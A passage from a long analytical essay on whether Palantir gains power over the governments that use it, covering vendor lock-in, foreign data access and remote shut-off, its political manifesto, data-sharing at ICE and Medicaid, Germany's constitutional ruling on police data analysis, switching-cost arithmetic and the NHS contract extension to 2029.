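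Then the staff who understood the old databases retire, and their successors learn only the new interface. After that, no one in the office can say exactly what a replacement would have to do. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has encouraged governments to buy software rather than build it. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, he argued that building in-house out of fear of "vendor lock" wastes money and can delay important technology by years. He may well be right about the delays, but an agency that never builds software will have fewer engineers who can judge what it buys.

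This loss of knowledge is harder to establish than the reliance that comes before it. Many public bodies had few such engineers before Palantir arrived, and the committee recalled the NHS's National Programme for IT as one of several earlier projects that had gone badly. If Mosley is right that NHS staff now run much of the platform's data model themselves, they may even have learned from using it.

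In the last step, the company influences decisions without giving any order. Suppose a software update groups people by address and puts the households with the most warnings at the top of the list. Caseworkers start at the top, so a lodger with a clean record gets a visit because his landlord overstayed a visa. Nobody at the company told the office to visit him, and the minister has never heard of the setting. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a related form of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that people exercise power when they keep a question from coming up for decision, as well as when they win an open argument about it.

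Software defaults can have such effects. Microsoft's Excel used to turn the names of some human genes, such as MARCH1 and SEPT1, into dates. Scientists kept publishing data with these errors, and in 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that it had renamed the affected ones. But nobody would say that Microsoft governs genetics, because Microsoft neither intended nor asked for the change, and scientists noticed the problem and worked around it.

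For the immigration office, too, critics need to show more than that the software shapes what officials do. They need evidence that Palantir, rather than the customer, chose the category or the default, that the choice changed how the office treated people, and that officials either didn't know about it or couldn't reverse it. The International Policy Digest essay doesn't establish this for any particular decision. Palantir says customers build their own models and decide who sees what. Contracts seldom record who chose a default, so they can't settle the dispute. A better source would be the system's change log, checked against what officials remember approving and how cases turned out before and after the change.

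William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, objects mainly to Palantir's efforts to shape policy by hiring former officials and funding campaigns. He told France 24 that the company is "reaching far beyond its lane" (Millar, 2026). He thinks a vendor should supply technology for policies that the democratic process has already settled. Weapons makers also try to shape policy in these ways, so his complaint could be fair without making Palantir unusual.

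Diederick van Wijk of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, told Millar that Palantir's theatrical executives make it an attractive scapegoat. He thinks the technology would have arrived anyway and that critics should look at how it changes policing and war. If he is right, whichever company built the platform would have the same influence. The committee's preferred remedy is a British supplier, which would protect the NHS from some foreign orders but could set a bad default as easily as an American one.

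### Foreign access to the data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 followed Microsoft's refusal to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a communications or cloud-computing provider subject to American law must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are stored abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order. In some cases the provider can ask a judge to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. Britain has had an agreement with the United States under the Act since 2022. American investigators can't use the agreement to target people in Britain, but they keep their other legal powers.

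Palantir has replied that the NHS controls its own data, the radio station kmfm reported. This reply matters legally because an American court couldn't make the company produce records it has no way of getting. But the NHS's ownership of the data isn't a defence by itself, since a company can control data that belong to somebody else. Carroll describes reports that Palantir had "unlimited access" to identifiable patient information, which particularly troubled the committee. Wider access for its engineers would make it harder for the company to argue to a judge that it can't get the records.

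Removing Palantir wouldn't put NHS data beyond the reach of US authorities, because Amazon, which stores the platform's records in London, is also an American company. In 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said it had not happened. A customer is much better protected if it keeps the data on its own machines and holds the only encryption keys, as Poland's defence ministry says it will.

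### Refusal and remote shut-off

Switching off a foreign government's software would take sanctions, export restrictions or a decision by the company itself, since the CLOUD Act gives nobody that power. Europeans began to take the possibility more seriously in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

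Letting the customer keep its data does little to answer this fear, because the customer would still lose the software that combines the data. A hospital could go back to its older record system and telephone calls, though some operations would be delayed, but a commander in battle might have no alternative. If Palantir hosts the system, it could presumably end access at once. A copy on the customer's own servers might keep working for a while without updates, unless it needed Palantir to renew a licence.

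The closest real case of a supplier limiting a state's military operations involves Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Much of the Ukrainian army came to rely on it after Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink had no coverage. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend coverage there. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn coverage off, but later corrected this to say it had never been on. In July 2025, however, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shut-off elsewhere in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Kherson, and that troops had lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

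Even on Musk's own account, SpaceX met the refusal test, because a private person denied a Ukrainian attack the communications it needed, and Ukraine had no other network to use that night. The Pentagon reduced the problem in 2023 by signing its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the US government some say over the terms.

There is no public record of Palantir doing anything comparable, such as switching off a government's software or blocking a particular operation. The known disputes are about governments that didn't want to buy from it. Palantir sued the US Army in 2016, and The New Arab reports that it began legal action after London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million police contract in May 2026. The lack of a record is only moderately reassuring, because much of Palantir's work is secret and a customer that fears a refusal may give in before anyone makes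 a threat.

Other technology companies have refused governments, but with less effect than Musk. Google ended its work on Maven after its employees protested, and the Pentagon continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after finding evidence that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit had reportedly already begun moving its data elsewhere. Both refusals caused delay and inconvenience, but the customers could still do the work. The more quickly a government could replace Palantir, the more a refusal by the company would resemble Google's rather than Musk's.

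### The 22-point statement

Palantir's political statements have done a lot to spread the idea that it wants to govern. Over a weekend in April 2026, it posted a 22-point statement on X drawn from *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. The post had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

The first of Palantir's points, as Naked Capitalism (2026) reproduced it, is that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the United States and that its engineers must help to defend the country. Palantir also said that deterrence will come to rest on AI rather than nuclear weapons, that Germany and Japan should rearm, and that technology companies should help to fight violent crime. These positions would suit a company that sells to armies and police forces. In the remaining points, which are less related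 to its business, the company called for compulsory national service, rejected "vacant and hollow pluralism", and described some cultures as "regressive and harmful".

The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde called the statement "Technofascism pure" and said that Europe should stop working with the company, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). *Palantir's Manifesto Is a Return to American Tradition*, a sympathetic commentary in The American Mind, presented it as a revival of older national ideas. Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, recalled thinking when he read the book that it should have been a tweet. Hartung (2025) criticised the book when it came out. He accepted the appeal of a common national purpose but not Karp's choice of one, which he described as a more efficient way to build killing machines.

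Palantir's published statements, including the 22 points, are not evidence of how much power it has. The company would have the same contracts and access to the same systems if it had published nothing. Posting the same points would not make a stationery firm any harder for ministries to replace, because they could still buy paper elsewhere.

The statement is better evidence of how Palantir would use any power it has. It makes a walkout like Google's over Maven look unlikely at Palantir, which will reassure the Pentagon. A British or Polish minister might be less reassured, because the statement shows which country the company believes it owes a duty to, and that could matter more than the contract in a quarrel with Washington. It also seems to conflict with Mosley's assurance that parliaments and courts, rather than boardrooms, should decide what is right and wrong. A company can hold strong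 opinions about conscription and still do what its customers ask, as many civil servants do. But British civil servants have to keep such opinions out of their work, and a minister can discipline them if they don't.

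## The case that Palantir extends the power of the executive, not its own

A third group of critics worries more about how effectively Palantir serves governments than about the chance that it might disobey them. They think the software greatly expands what presidents, ministers and police chiefs can do, at the expense of legislatures, courts and the people whose records officials can now search.

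Civil-liberties groups in several countries argue that Palantir extends the power of the executive, not its own. In the United States, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that a 2025 presidential order on data sharing serves deportation at the expense of privacy. In Germany, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte won a constitutional case in 2023 against automated data analysis by the police. In May 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees signed a public letter, first reported by NPR, that accused the company of abandoning its founding principles and helping to normalise authoritarianism.

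### Why outsourcing can strengthen the people in charge

The law professor Jon Michaels made the general argument in *Constitutional Coup* (2017). Congress has let federal agencies make rules, enforce them and judge disputes, although the Constitution separates these powers. Michaels argues that a second set of checks developed inside the agencies to compensate. Presidents appoint agency leaders, but permanent civil servants do most of the agencies' work, and the law protects them from dismissal for political reasons. Outsiders can comment on proposed rules, request records and sue.

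A civil servant who thinks an instruction is illegal can object and, in principle, keep her job, while a contractor who objects may lose the next contract. Much of the law on public records also doesn't apply to contractors. An agency's political head can therefore gain power when the agency hands work to a company, even if the company gains only money.

In *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), Paul Verkuil argued that the Constitution reserves important public decisions for government officers, and that agencies were losing the staff they needed to supervise contractors. On his account, outsourcing can shift power from an agency head to a company as well as strengthen the agency head, so the book also supports those who fear Palantir's own power.

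Both authors wrote mainly about companies doing officials' jobs, but ICE officers who use Palantir's software still make the arrests themselves. The authors' argument applies better to the technical work of joining records. An agency's own database staff might have asked whether joining them was legal, or taken years to do it.

### How a contract can do the work of a law

Governments collect records for particular purposes under separate laws. Patients give an address to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, so that it can pay for their treatment. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency needs the person's consent to disclose such a record, with certain exceptions. One is for a "routine use", which the agency largely defines for itself by publishing a notice. Tax returns have stronger protection, which Congress added in 1976 after President Nixon's staff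 tried to use them against his opponents.

For a long time, much of people's privacy came from the difficulty of combining records about them. The US Supreme Court recognised this in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a person's criminal-history file from journalists even though courthouses around the country held much of the same information. The judges thought that scattered records had a "practical obscurity" which a computerised summary would remove.

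Suppose an immigration office wants current addresses for 10,000 people, and an analyst needs two hours to search four databases for each one. The job takes 20,000 hours, or about eleven analysts working for a year. The office might have to ask the legislature for the money, and legislators could ask what it was for and refuse. If linked software cuts each search to two minutes, one analyst can finish in about two months. The office then needs only a purchase order, so it no longer has to ask the legislature.

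Buying software can't make an unlawful data transfer lawful, so this argument is strongest where a statute lets the agency decide whether to share data. Legislatures may also want what the executive wants. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra funding, so software that let ICE avoid asking for money can't explain its growth since then.

### What American agencies have done

President Trump's order of March 2025 targeted administrative barriers to data sharing. The stated purpose of the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) is to cut duplication and help the government detect overpayments and fraud. Agency heads had to rescind or change guidance that impeded sharing unclassified information, according to Law & Crime's *Trump admin violating FOIA by refusing to release documents about Palantir*. They also had to secure "unfettered access" to data from state programmes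 that receive federal money, including data in third-party databases, according to Akin Gump's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025). These duties apply only as far as the law allows, so the Privacy Act and the tax-secrecy rules remained in force.

Palantir's work at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began long before the order. The IRS had bought the company's technology since 2014 and awarded it more than $200 million, according to WIRED reporting quoted in The WinePress's *IRS Contracts Palantir To Create Tool For 'Highest-Value' Audits*. In 2025 the IRS paid $1.8 million for a pilot tool to help auditors choose cases. It asked for methods covering disaster relief claims, clean-energy credits for homes, and gift-tax returns. The contract limited Palantir to data already in the tool.

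The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led, wanted something much broader, a "mega API" that would give staff a single connection to IRS records and let them compare those records with other agencies' data. One source told WIRED that the team hoped Foundry would become the "read center of all IRS systems". The audit tool uses tax records to check taxes, which is why Congress let the IRS collect them. The larger plan is closer to what these critics fear, but WIRED's source described a goal rather than a finished system.

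ImmigrationOS, ICE's software for managing deportation cases, is a better example of the government using a contract to do what might once have needed a public decision. In April 2025 ICE added the project, at about $30 million, to an existing Palantir contract. ICE wanted the software to help it find people it had prioritised for removal, track people who leave the country on their own, and make deportations more efficient, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE*. The agency cited presidential orders in its justification.

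ICE's published reason for the direct award was that no other vendor could deliver a prototype in less than six months, according to a WIRED passage carried in Briefly's *ICE Is Paying Palantir $30 Million to Build 'ImmigrationOS' Surveillance Platform*. ICE wanted the prototype by 25 September 2025. Using the existing contract let it move quickly and avoid a competition, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*.

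ICE itself set the short deadline, which favoured Palantir because the company already supplied the agency's case-management system. A competition would have taken longer, but it would also have made ICE describe the system publicly before buying it. ICE has since committed about $303 million to three Palantir orders, though it may not have paid all of that, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*.

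### Medicaid records and the limits of a court order

A dispute over Medicaid data is the best evidence so far that courts struggle to control shared records. *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of NPR's reporting, describes a lawsuit by more than 20 Democratic state attorneys general. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give ICE some basic details, such as home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in those states. In January 2026 officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

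Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, and ICE was under orders to delete the improper data. In July the government admitted that health officials had accidentally sent the file on millions of people again. ICE deleted that copy, then found that six users still had the January version. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not be certain it had found every variation. The states' filings also revealed that data had gone to Palantir, which runs ELITE, an app that shows agents where potential deportees live. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset.

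The government exceeded the judge's limits before anyone outside the government knew where the data had gone. This supports the view that the executive gains power at the courts' expense, though ICE said it had not used the re-sent file for law enforcement. The judge scheduled an August hearing to clarify which people's data ICE may receive, and the Justice Department asked him to widen the list.

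### Palantir's denial and the inquiries

Palantir denied in June 2025 that it was building a master database of Americans, after The New York Times reported on its growing role in linking federal data. Even if the denial is true, it doesn't answer these critics' main worry, because officials don't need a single database if they can search several together. It also matters little to the people in those records whether Palantir or the agency holds them.

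The company also argues that its software protects people. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* published an internal document in which Palantir told staff that its ICE work could promote accountability and "enable fair treatment" of immigrants. According to Banner and Backbone, Karp told CNBC in February 2026 that critics of ICE should be "out there protesting for more Palantir" because the product makes users follow constitutional rules on data.

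The access controls and search logs behind that claim are only as strict as the agency makes them, so someone outside the chain of command has to read the logs. Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, would be the obvious choice, but Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025.

In June 2025, Democrats in Congress, including Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also pressed Palantir over a possible "mega-database", according to Common Dreams' *Dems Press Palantir on Trump-Era Contracts for 'Mega-Database' of Americans' Info* (2025). They were in the minority and couldn't issue subpoenas on their own. *Palantir Hires Ex-Senator Jon Tester as Democrats Prepare Scrutiny Push*, a news item carried by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, indicates that more questions are coming and that the company has hired a former Democratic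 senator.

Agencies have been slow to answer records requests. American Oversight, another watchdog group, asked several agencies in the summer of 2025 for their Palantir contracts, data-access rules and emails. Law & Crime reported that by the time the group sued in April 2026, only the IRS had sent even an interim response, with 619 pages of records.

### What the German court required

German police need a statute to analyse data in this way, and in February 2023 the country's highest court ruled that the statutes in Hesse and Hamburg were too loose. Police in Hesse were using hessenDATA thousands of times a year. The platform runs on Palantir's Gotham, according to Dr. Web's *Palantir in fünf Bundesländern*. Hamburg had never used its similar law.

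The judges accepted that automated analysis can help prevent serious crime. They objected that the two laws set almost no limits on the data or the methods, so police could build profiles of people "with just one click". Witnesses, victims and bystanders also appear in police files, and a wrong connection could turn them into suspects. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, even where the technology didn't exist yet.

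The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the more an analysis can reveal, the stronger the grounds police need. The main threshold is an "identifiable danger", which roughly means that specific facts point to a coming harm, even if its details are unclear.

| What the statute allows | What it must require |
|---|---|
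| Broad data and open-ended methods that can produce profiles or predictions | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb or liberty |
| Narrower data or methods, which intrude less | An identifiable danger if the aim is to prevent at least considerable crimes; possibly a lower threshold if the aim is to protect particularly weighty interests |
| Only insights that police could realistically have reached by hand, more slowly | Compliance with the rules on what each record may be used for can be enough |

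The last row is a problem for critics who object to speed itself. The German judges were more concerned about generating new knowledge about people than about finding existing knowledge faster. By their reasoning, easy searches are much less of a problem if the law limits the use of each record to its proper purpose.

Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until September 2023 at the latest, but only when police suspected that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would threaten life, limb or national security. Police also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone taps, undercover agents and other intrusive surveillance.

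The ruling restricted only the state, so Palantir could go on selling the same product. Hesse would have faced the same limits if its police had written the software themselves.

### What German authorities did next

Politicians responded by passing new laws. Euro Security's *New analysis system for the Bavarian police* (2023) reported that on the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own analysis system. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of legislation across the country. He notes that in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security services' use of information, the court had also asked for corrections rather than rejecting a power outright.

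North Rhine-Westphalia has broadened its police powers to allow self-learning systems and let police train AI on their data. The government had originally defended the automated data analysis as a minor intrusion because it did not use AI. The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, doubts that the law is constitutional and says legislators ignored all her objections, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW*, an article on netzpolitik.org.

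Other critics think legislators have neglected the court's advice. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that lawmakers could make the analysis less intrusive by choosing which databases to include, but seldom do. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging police records into a permanent pool is itself a serious intrusion, even before anyone runs a search, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they don't say whose data may enter the pool or how long it may stay.

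The need for a statute has slowed the federal police more than the states. In April 2026 the cabinet approved bills to give the federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office powers of automated data analysis, but in October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described these powers as planned. A new federal police law took effect that month. CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) lists spyware and drones among the law's powers, but not automated data analysis.

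Police in four states were using Palantir's software at the start of December 2026, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, also from netzpolitik.org. Bäuerle reports that two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. GFF (2025) has challenged Bavaria's law.

German legislatures have been able to decide the issue, and most have given the police what they wanted. If anyone there has lost power, it is mainly citizens, who have to rely on another long court case.

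### Who should be restrained

If ICE replaced Palantir with equally good software written by its own staff at half the price, people who worry about overcharging would be pleased, and so would those who think a private company is taking part in governing. But a deportation officer would still receive a patient's address from Medicaid. Critics of executive power want to restrain the officer through laws on when agencies may combine records, approval by a judge, and independent checks on searches.

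Their argument depends on Palantir continuing to obey the executive. The contractors Michaels describes obey because the agency can drop them, but ICE has repeatedly said that it has no substitute for Palantir. In its justification for an earlier award, ICE (2019) explained that other companies with similar experience couldn't modify its case-management system because they had no access to Gotham's source code. In 2025 its market research again suggested that no other vendor could do the work, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS to sole-source Investigative Case Management (ICM) system contract to Palantir*. Like Britain's grid operator, ICE had a reason to exaggerate its dependence, but the lack of access to source code is harder to dismiss because it is a specific obstacle.

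A company in that position could raise its price or refuse to build a search that officials wanted. Refusing might protect the public if the search were illegal, but voters would have no say in the decision, and the government can put pressure on the company to comply.

Vague laws could also give the company influence without any refusal. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complains that Hesse's revised statute leaves how the system works, and how deeply it intrudes, to the technical implementation. Whoever configures the software would then set some of the rules. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *A New Operating System of the State* that such platforms shape what information authorities see, and so how state power is organised. If they are right, the executive and the company can gain power at the same time.

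ICE has planned a single store for all its law enforcement data, the "Icehouse", built with open-source tools, according to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*. This could reduce its reliance on Palantir, because another supplier should find it easier to work with data in that form. That supplier would still have to replace the case-management system and ImmigrationOS, which Palantir built on top of that system.

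## Whether governments can leave

Several public bodies have stopped using Palantir's software, and others have examined it and decided not to buy it. Their experience is better evidence on the exit test than contract wording, because it shows what leaving involved and how long it took. The cases range from a ministry that built its own replacement to the NHS, which will keep Palantir until March 2029 while it looks for another supplier.

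### The arithmetic of lock-in

A customer that is thinking of leaving has to weigh a cost it pays once against a disadvantage it bears every year. Call the switching cost S, and let T be the number of years for which the customer will still need the service. Suppose the current supplier is worse than its best rival by d a year, counting both a higher price and the money value of poorer service. Staying costs the customer d × T and leaving costs S, so leaving pays only when:

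d > S ÷ T

A hypothetical agency would have to spend £60 million to change suppliers and needs the service for another six years, so switching would cost an average of £10 million a year. If a rival offers the same service for £50 million a year, the current supplier can charge up to £60 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving. The supplier could also keep its price at £50 million and let the service's value to the agency fall by up to £10 million a year.

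The prospect of this margin gives suppliers a reason to offer new customers a bargain. The price of Palantir's pandemic contracts with the NHS rose from £1 to £1 million and then £23 million within six months, according to openDemocracy's *The UK government has ended Palantir’s NHS data deal*. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer called this kind of pricing "bargains-then-ripoffs" in a 2007 review of the research. The rise doesn't prove that Palantir planned to overcharge. It took on the first NHS work in an emergency, and the £23 million paid for two years.

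Delay raises the threshold in two ways. Staff go on building their routines around the platform, so S grows, and fewer years remain in which a better supplier could repay the cost of moving. If S grows by g a year and the new supplier takes D years to arrive, leaving pays only when:

d > (S + g × D) ÷ (T − D)

If the invented agency needs two years to hold a tender and move its data, and the cost of moving grows by £10 million a year over that time, the threshold becomes £80 million ÷ 4, or £20 million a year. The delay doubles how much worse the current supplier can be and still keep the agency as a customer.

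A health service will need to combine its records indefinitely, so T is long and the threshold should be low. But officials may act as if T were short. A minister who expects to serve two years would see all the disruption and little of the saving. With the agency's original figures, she would tolerate a disadvantage of £30 million a year.

The design of Palantir's software tends to make S large. *Inside FDP*, Bartlett's series of articles about the Federated Data Platform, explains that even the best of the NHS's other data platforms keep the data in one place, the descriptions of the data in another and the applications in a third. The people who run them have to maintain the connections by hand, but they can replace one part and keep the others. Palantir's Foundry puts the data, the access rules, the applications and the actions into a single layer. Bartlett presents this as its main advantage,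 because a nurse can act on the data without leaving the screen. However, a customer who leaves Foundry has to replace everything in that layer. The safeguard Mosley described to MPs, exporting the records in an open format, covers only part of it.

### The NHS break clause

The NHS had kept Palantir once before because it ran out of time to replace it. In December 2022 it bought another six months of its pandemic data system for £11.5 million, about twice the previous rate, Tech Monitor's *NHS agrees £11.5m Palantir contract extension as costs soar* reported. According to the official notice, replacing Palantir would mean running two procurements for the same service at once, which would be "both impractical and uneconomic". Phil Booth of medConfidential, a privacy group, said that NHS England had twice failed to issue the tender for a permanent platform, which, if true, means its own delay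 created the reason for staying with Palantir.

NHS England eventually held the competition, and Palantir's group won the contract of up to £330 million in November 2023. Powell (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the NHS committed itself for three years from March 2024, with options to extend the contract in stages to seven years. Politicians use "break clause" to mean the option not to extend in March 2027. The NHS could leave then without breaking its commitment, but it had to tell Palantir by December 2026.

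Two committees of MPs urged the government to take this opportunity. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did so in June 2026, mainly because of the risks of relying on a few foreign suppliers. The Health and Social Care Committee followed with a letter to the health innovation minister, according to a Register article that SoylentNews reposted in July. Its MPs worried that mistrust of Palantir would lead patients to withhold their data. They also noted that the government had admitted some hospital trusts already had better tools than the platform. Layla Moran, the committee's chair, called the platform "evidently not the only show in town", as quoted in Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*.

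The health committee wanted ministers to begin assessing alternatives at once so that a replacement could be ready by March 2027. That would have been very hard to do through a new national tender, because the government expects its next tender for the platform to take 18 months. To finish by March 2027, the tender would have had to start in September 2025, nine months before either committee made its recommendation. Meeting the deadline would have required a quicker route, such as letting trusts use tools that other parts of the NHS had already built.

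In early November, the Financial Times reported that a government review had reached a similar conclusion. The review found that switching suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, and ministers were considering a British replacement in two years' time, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

James Frith, the new health innovation minister, announced the decision in the House of Commons on 16 November. Palantir's contract will continue until March 2029, and a tender for its replacement will begin in the second half of 2027. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*). He said the new tender would emphasise open standards and the ability to work across different systems, so that the NHS would not be tied to one technology.

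Frith gave reasons for the decision that any large customer might give: more choice, greater resilience, less dependence on one supplier and better value in the long run. He said the decision was not based on the politics of Palantir's executives, the countries where it works or its other customers, according to AGI's *Perché la sanità britannica chiuderà il contratto con Palantir* (2026). By citing dependence on one supplier, the government accepts that the NHS relies too heavily on a single company, though it has decided to keep relying on it for now.

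The timetable leaves the hospitals that use the platform very little time to switch. If the tender opens in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish in January 2029, less than three months before the contract ends. If it opens after the start of October, it will finish after the contract has ended. Ministers can avoid this by preparing hospitals early, and Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) says that the transition will begin in January. Otherwise, they could face the same argument about disruption in late 2028, when the original contract would still allow two more years of extension.

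Palantir might also win the new contract. Frith didn't say whether it could bid. Stan reports that firms from outside the UK will be able to compete, although Good Law Project, a campaign group, described the plan as a search for British companies to replace Palantir. Britain belongs to a World Trade Organization agreement that limits discrimination against American bidders for public contracts. Ministers can exclude a particular company only on grounds listed in the Procurement Act 2023, such as serious misconduct or a threat to national security. Frith's assurance that Palantir's politics and other customers had played no part would make it harder to exclude the company for those reasons later.

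### Whether the NHS could have left in 2027

Foxglove argues that the government's review asked the wrong question. Hegarty (2026), writing for the group in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, said the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after it ends, during a "Termination Assistance Period". If so, ministers would not have needed a replacement by March 2027. Foxglove has an interest in making departure look easy, but the claim is plausible because such exit periods are common in British government contracts for large services.

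If Hegarty is right, both options open to ministers could have ended in March 2029, which is 24 months after March 2027 and also when the extended contract expires. In that case, the choice was less about how long hospitals would keep the software than about what Palantir would do in the meantime.

If ministers had ended the contract, hospitals would have had a strong reason to stop building on the platform, and Palantir would have had to help with the handover. Under the extension, Palantir can spend two more years adding hospitals and applications, which would make leaving harder. The company seems to value the extra time. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that on the morning of the announcement, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs to call the extension a "certainty" and explain how the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts.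 Palantir also told Politico that it would invest more in the UK.

Ministers had a respectable reason to prefer the extension. At a supplier event, Bartlett heard technology companies say that after reading about the break clause, they couldn't justify building products for the platform. Senior staff at some trusts had asked him whether they should invest in it. Ending the contract would have made this hesitation much worse, and hospitals would have spent two years on a platform that nobody was improving. But the same hesitation keeps S down, so a customer that wants to be able to leave has to accept some of it.

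Bartlett doubts that the NHS can leave in any useful sense. He thinks dropping Palantir would force the NHS to go backwards and then wait for another supplier to emerge, "perhaps in five years, perhaps in 10, perhaps never". He led the team that built the platform and knows it better than its critics do, though he also has a stake in its reputation. The tender will test his expectation that Palantir will have no credible rival, since the government is planning on at least one.

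The NHS case supports a fairly narrow conclusion about lock-in. In November 2026 it was too late for the NHS to put a new supplier in place by the following March, partly because nobody had started looking in time. Whether it can do so by 2029 depends on the cost of switching, which was missing from the public argument. The costed exit plan that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee requested would give that figure and let outsiders judge whether "too disruptive" meant £20 million or £200 million.

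### Governments that left or refused

| Public body | Use of Palantir's software | Replacement | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK health department | Social care data in the pandemic | A system the department would run itself | Ended in 2021 |
| UK housing ministry | Matching Ukrainian refugees with British hosts | The ministry's own system | Began in 2022 and ended by June 2026; the ministry says it saved millions |
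| UK Cabinet Office | Border flow tool | Not known | Ended in 2024 |
| Five East Midlands police forces | Trial | Not known | Ended at the trial stage |
| New York Police Department | Linking police records | Cobalt, which combined IBM products with the department's own software | About a year from first work to the planned switch in July 2017; Palantir's software had cost about $3.5m a year |
| France's domestic intelligence service (DGSI) | Counterterrorism analysis | Software from the French company ChapsVision | Began in 2016; announced its departure in summer 2026, but will not complete it before 2028 |

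The British housing ministry's replacement of Palantir's refugee-scheme software is the clearest example of a successful exit. Palantir supplied the software free when the scheme opened in 2022 and later charged millions of pounds for it, and the ministry then built its own system. europeanpowell reports the ministry's claim that the change saved millions, which suggests that S was small compared with the yearly price. The software was also unusually easy to replace because one ministry controlled the whole system, its purpose was narrow, and the rush of the first months had passed by the time the replacement was ready.

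A customer can leave Palantir but have trouble taking its analysis with it, as the New York Police Department found. BuzzFeed News reported in June 2017 that the department was cancelling its contract and had asked Palantir for the analysis its officers had produced with the software, in a standard format that would work in its new system. According to BuzzFeed, Palantir handed over a file that the department considered unusable and suggested that providing more would expose its intellectual property.

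The dispute was about the difference between data and analysis. The police had their own arrest reports and number-plate records all along, but they could lose the work officers had done with those records, such as deciding that two nicknames belonged to the same man and linking him to a car. If a department can't take those links with it, detectives have to make them again, and the amount to redo grows with every year of use. Mosley's assurances to MPs about open formats suggest that the company's terms or technology may have improved since 2017. A customer could check this before signing a long contract by exporting one finished piece of analysis and trying to open it in a competitor's product.

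France's domestic intelligence service is the most demanding customer in the table. It turned to Palantir after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, when no French company could offer an equivalent product, and in December 2025 it renewed the contract for three years. Months later, France announced that the service would move to ChapsVision. If the move happens in 2028, France will have taken about twelve years from its first contract with Palantir to replace it with a domestic supplier. This is encouraging for governments that are willing to wait and to support a local competitor. But France has not yet completed the move, and ChapsVision still has to show that its product can do the work.

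Some public bodies avoided the problem by never buying Palantir's software. The Greater Manchester Integrated Care Board, which oversees NHS services for 2.8 million people, refused to join the Federated Data Platform. It said that security risks remained and that its own technology was better, according to Yan and Sethi (2026) in *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears*. In 2025, the Swiss magazine Republik reported that the Swiss army's staff had studied Palantir's software in 2024 and advised looking for alternatives. The staff feared that American authorities could access Swiss data and that the army would need Palantir's specialists in a crisis, when they might not be available. Palantir disputed the reporting and went to court to demand a right of reply.

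These refusals show that an army or a health authority can do without Palantir if it hasn't yet built its work around the software. They are weaker evidence about customers who have. Greater Manchester also already had its own platform, so it lost little by refusing.

### Contracts without competition

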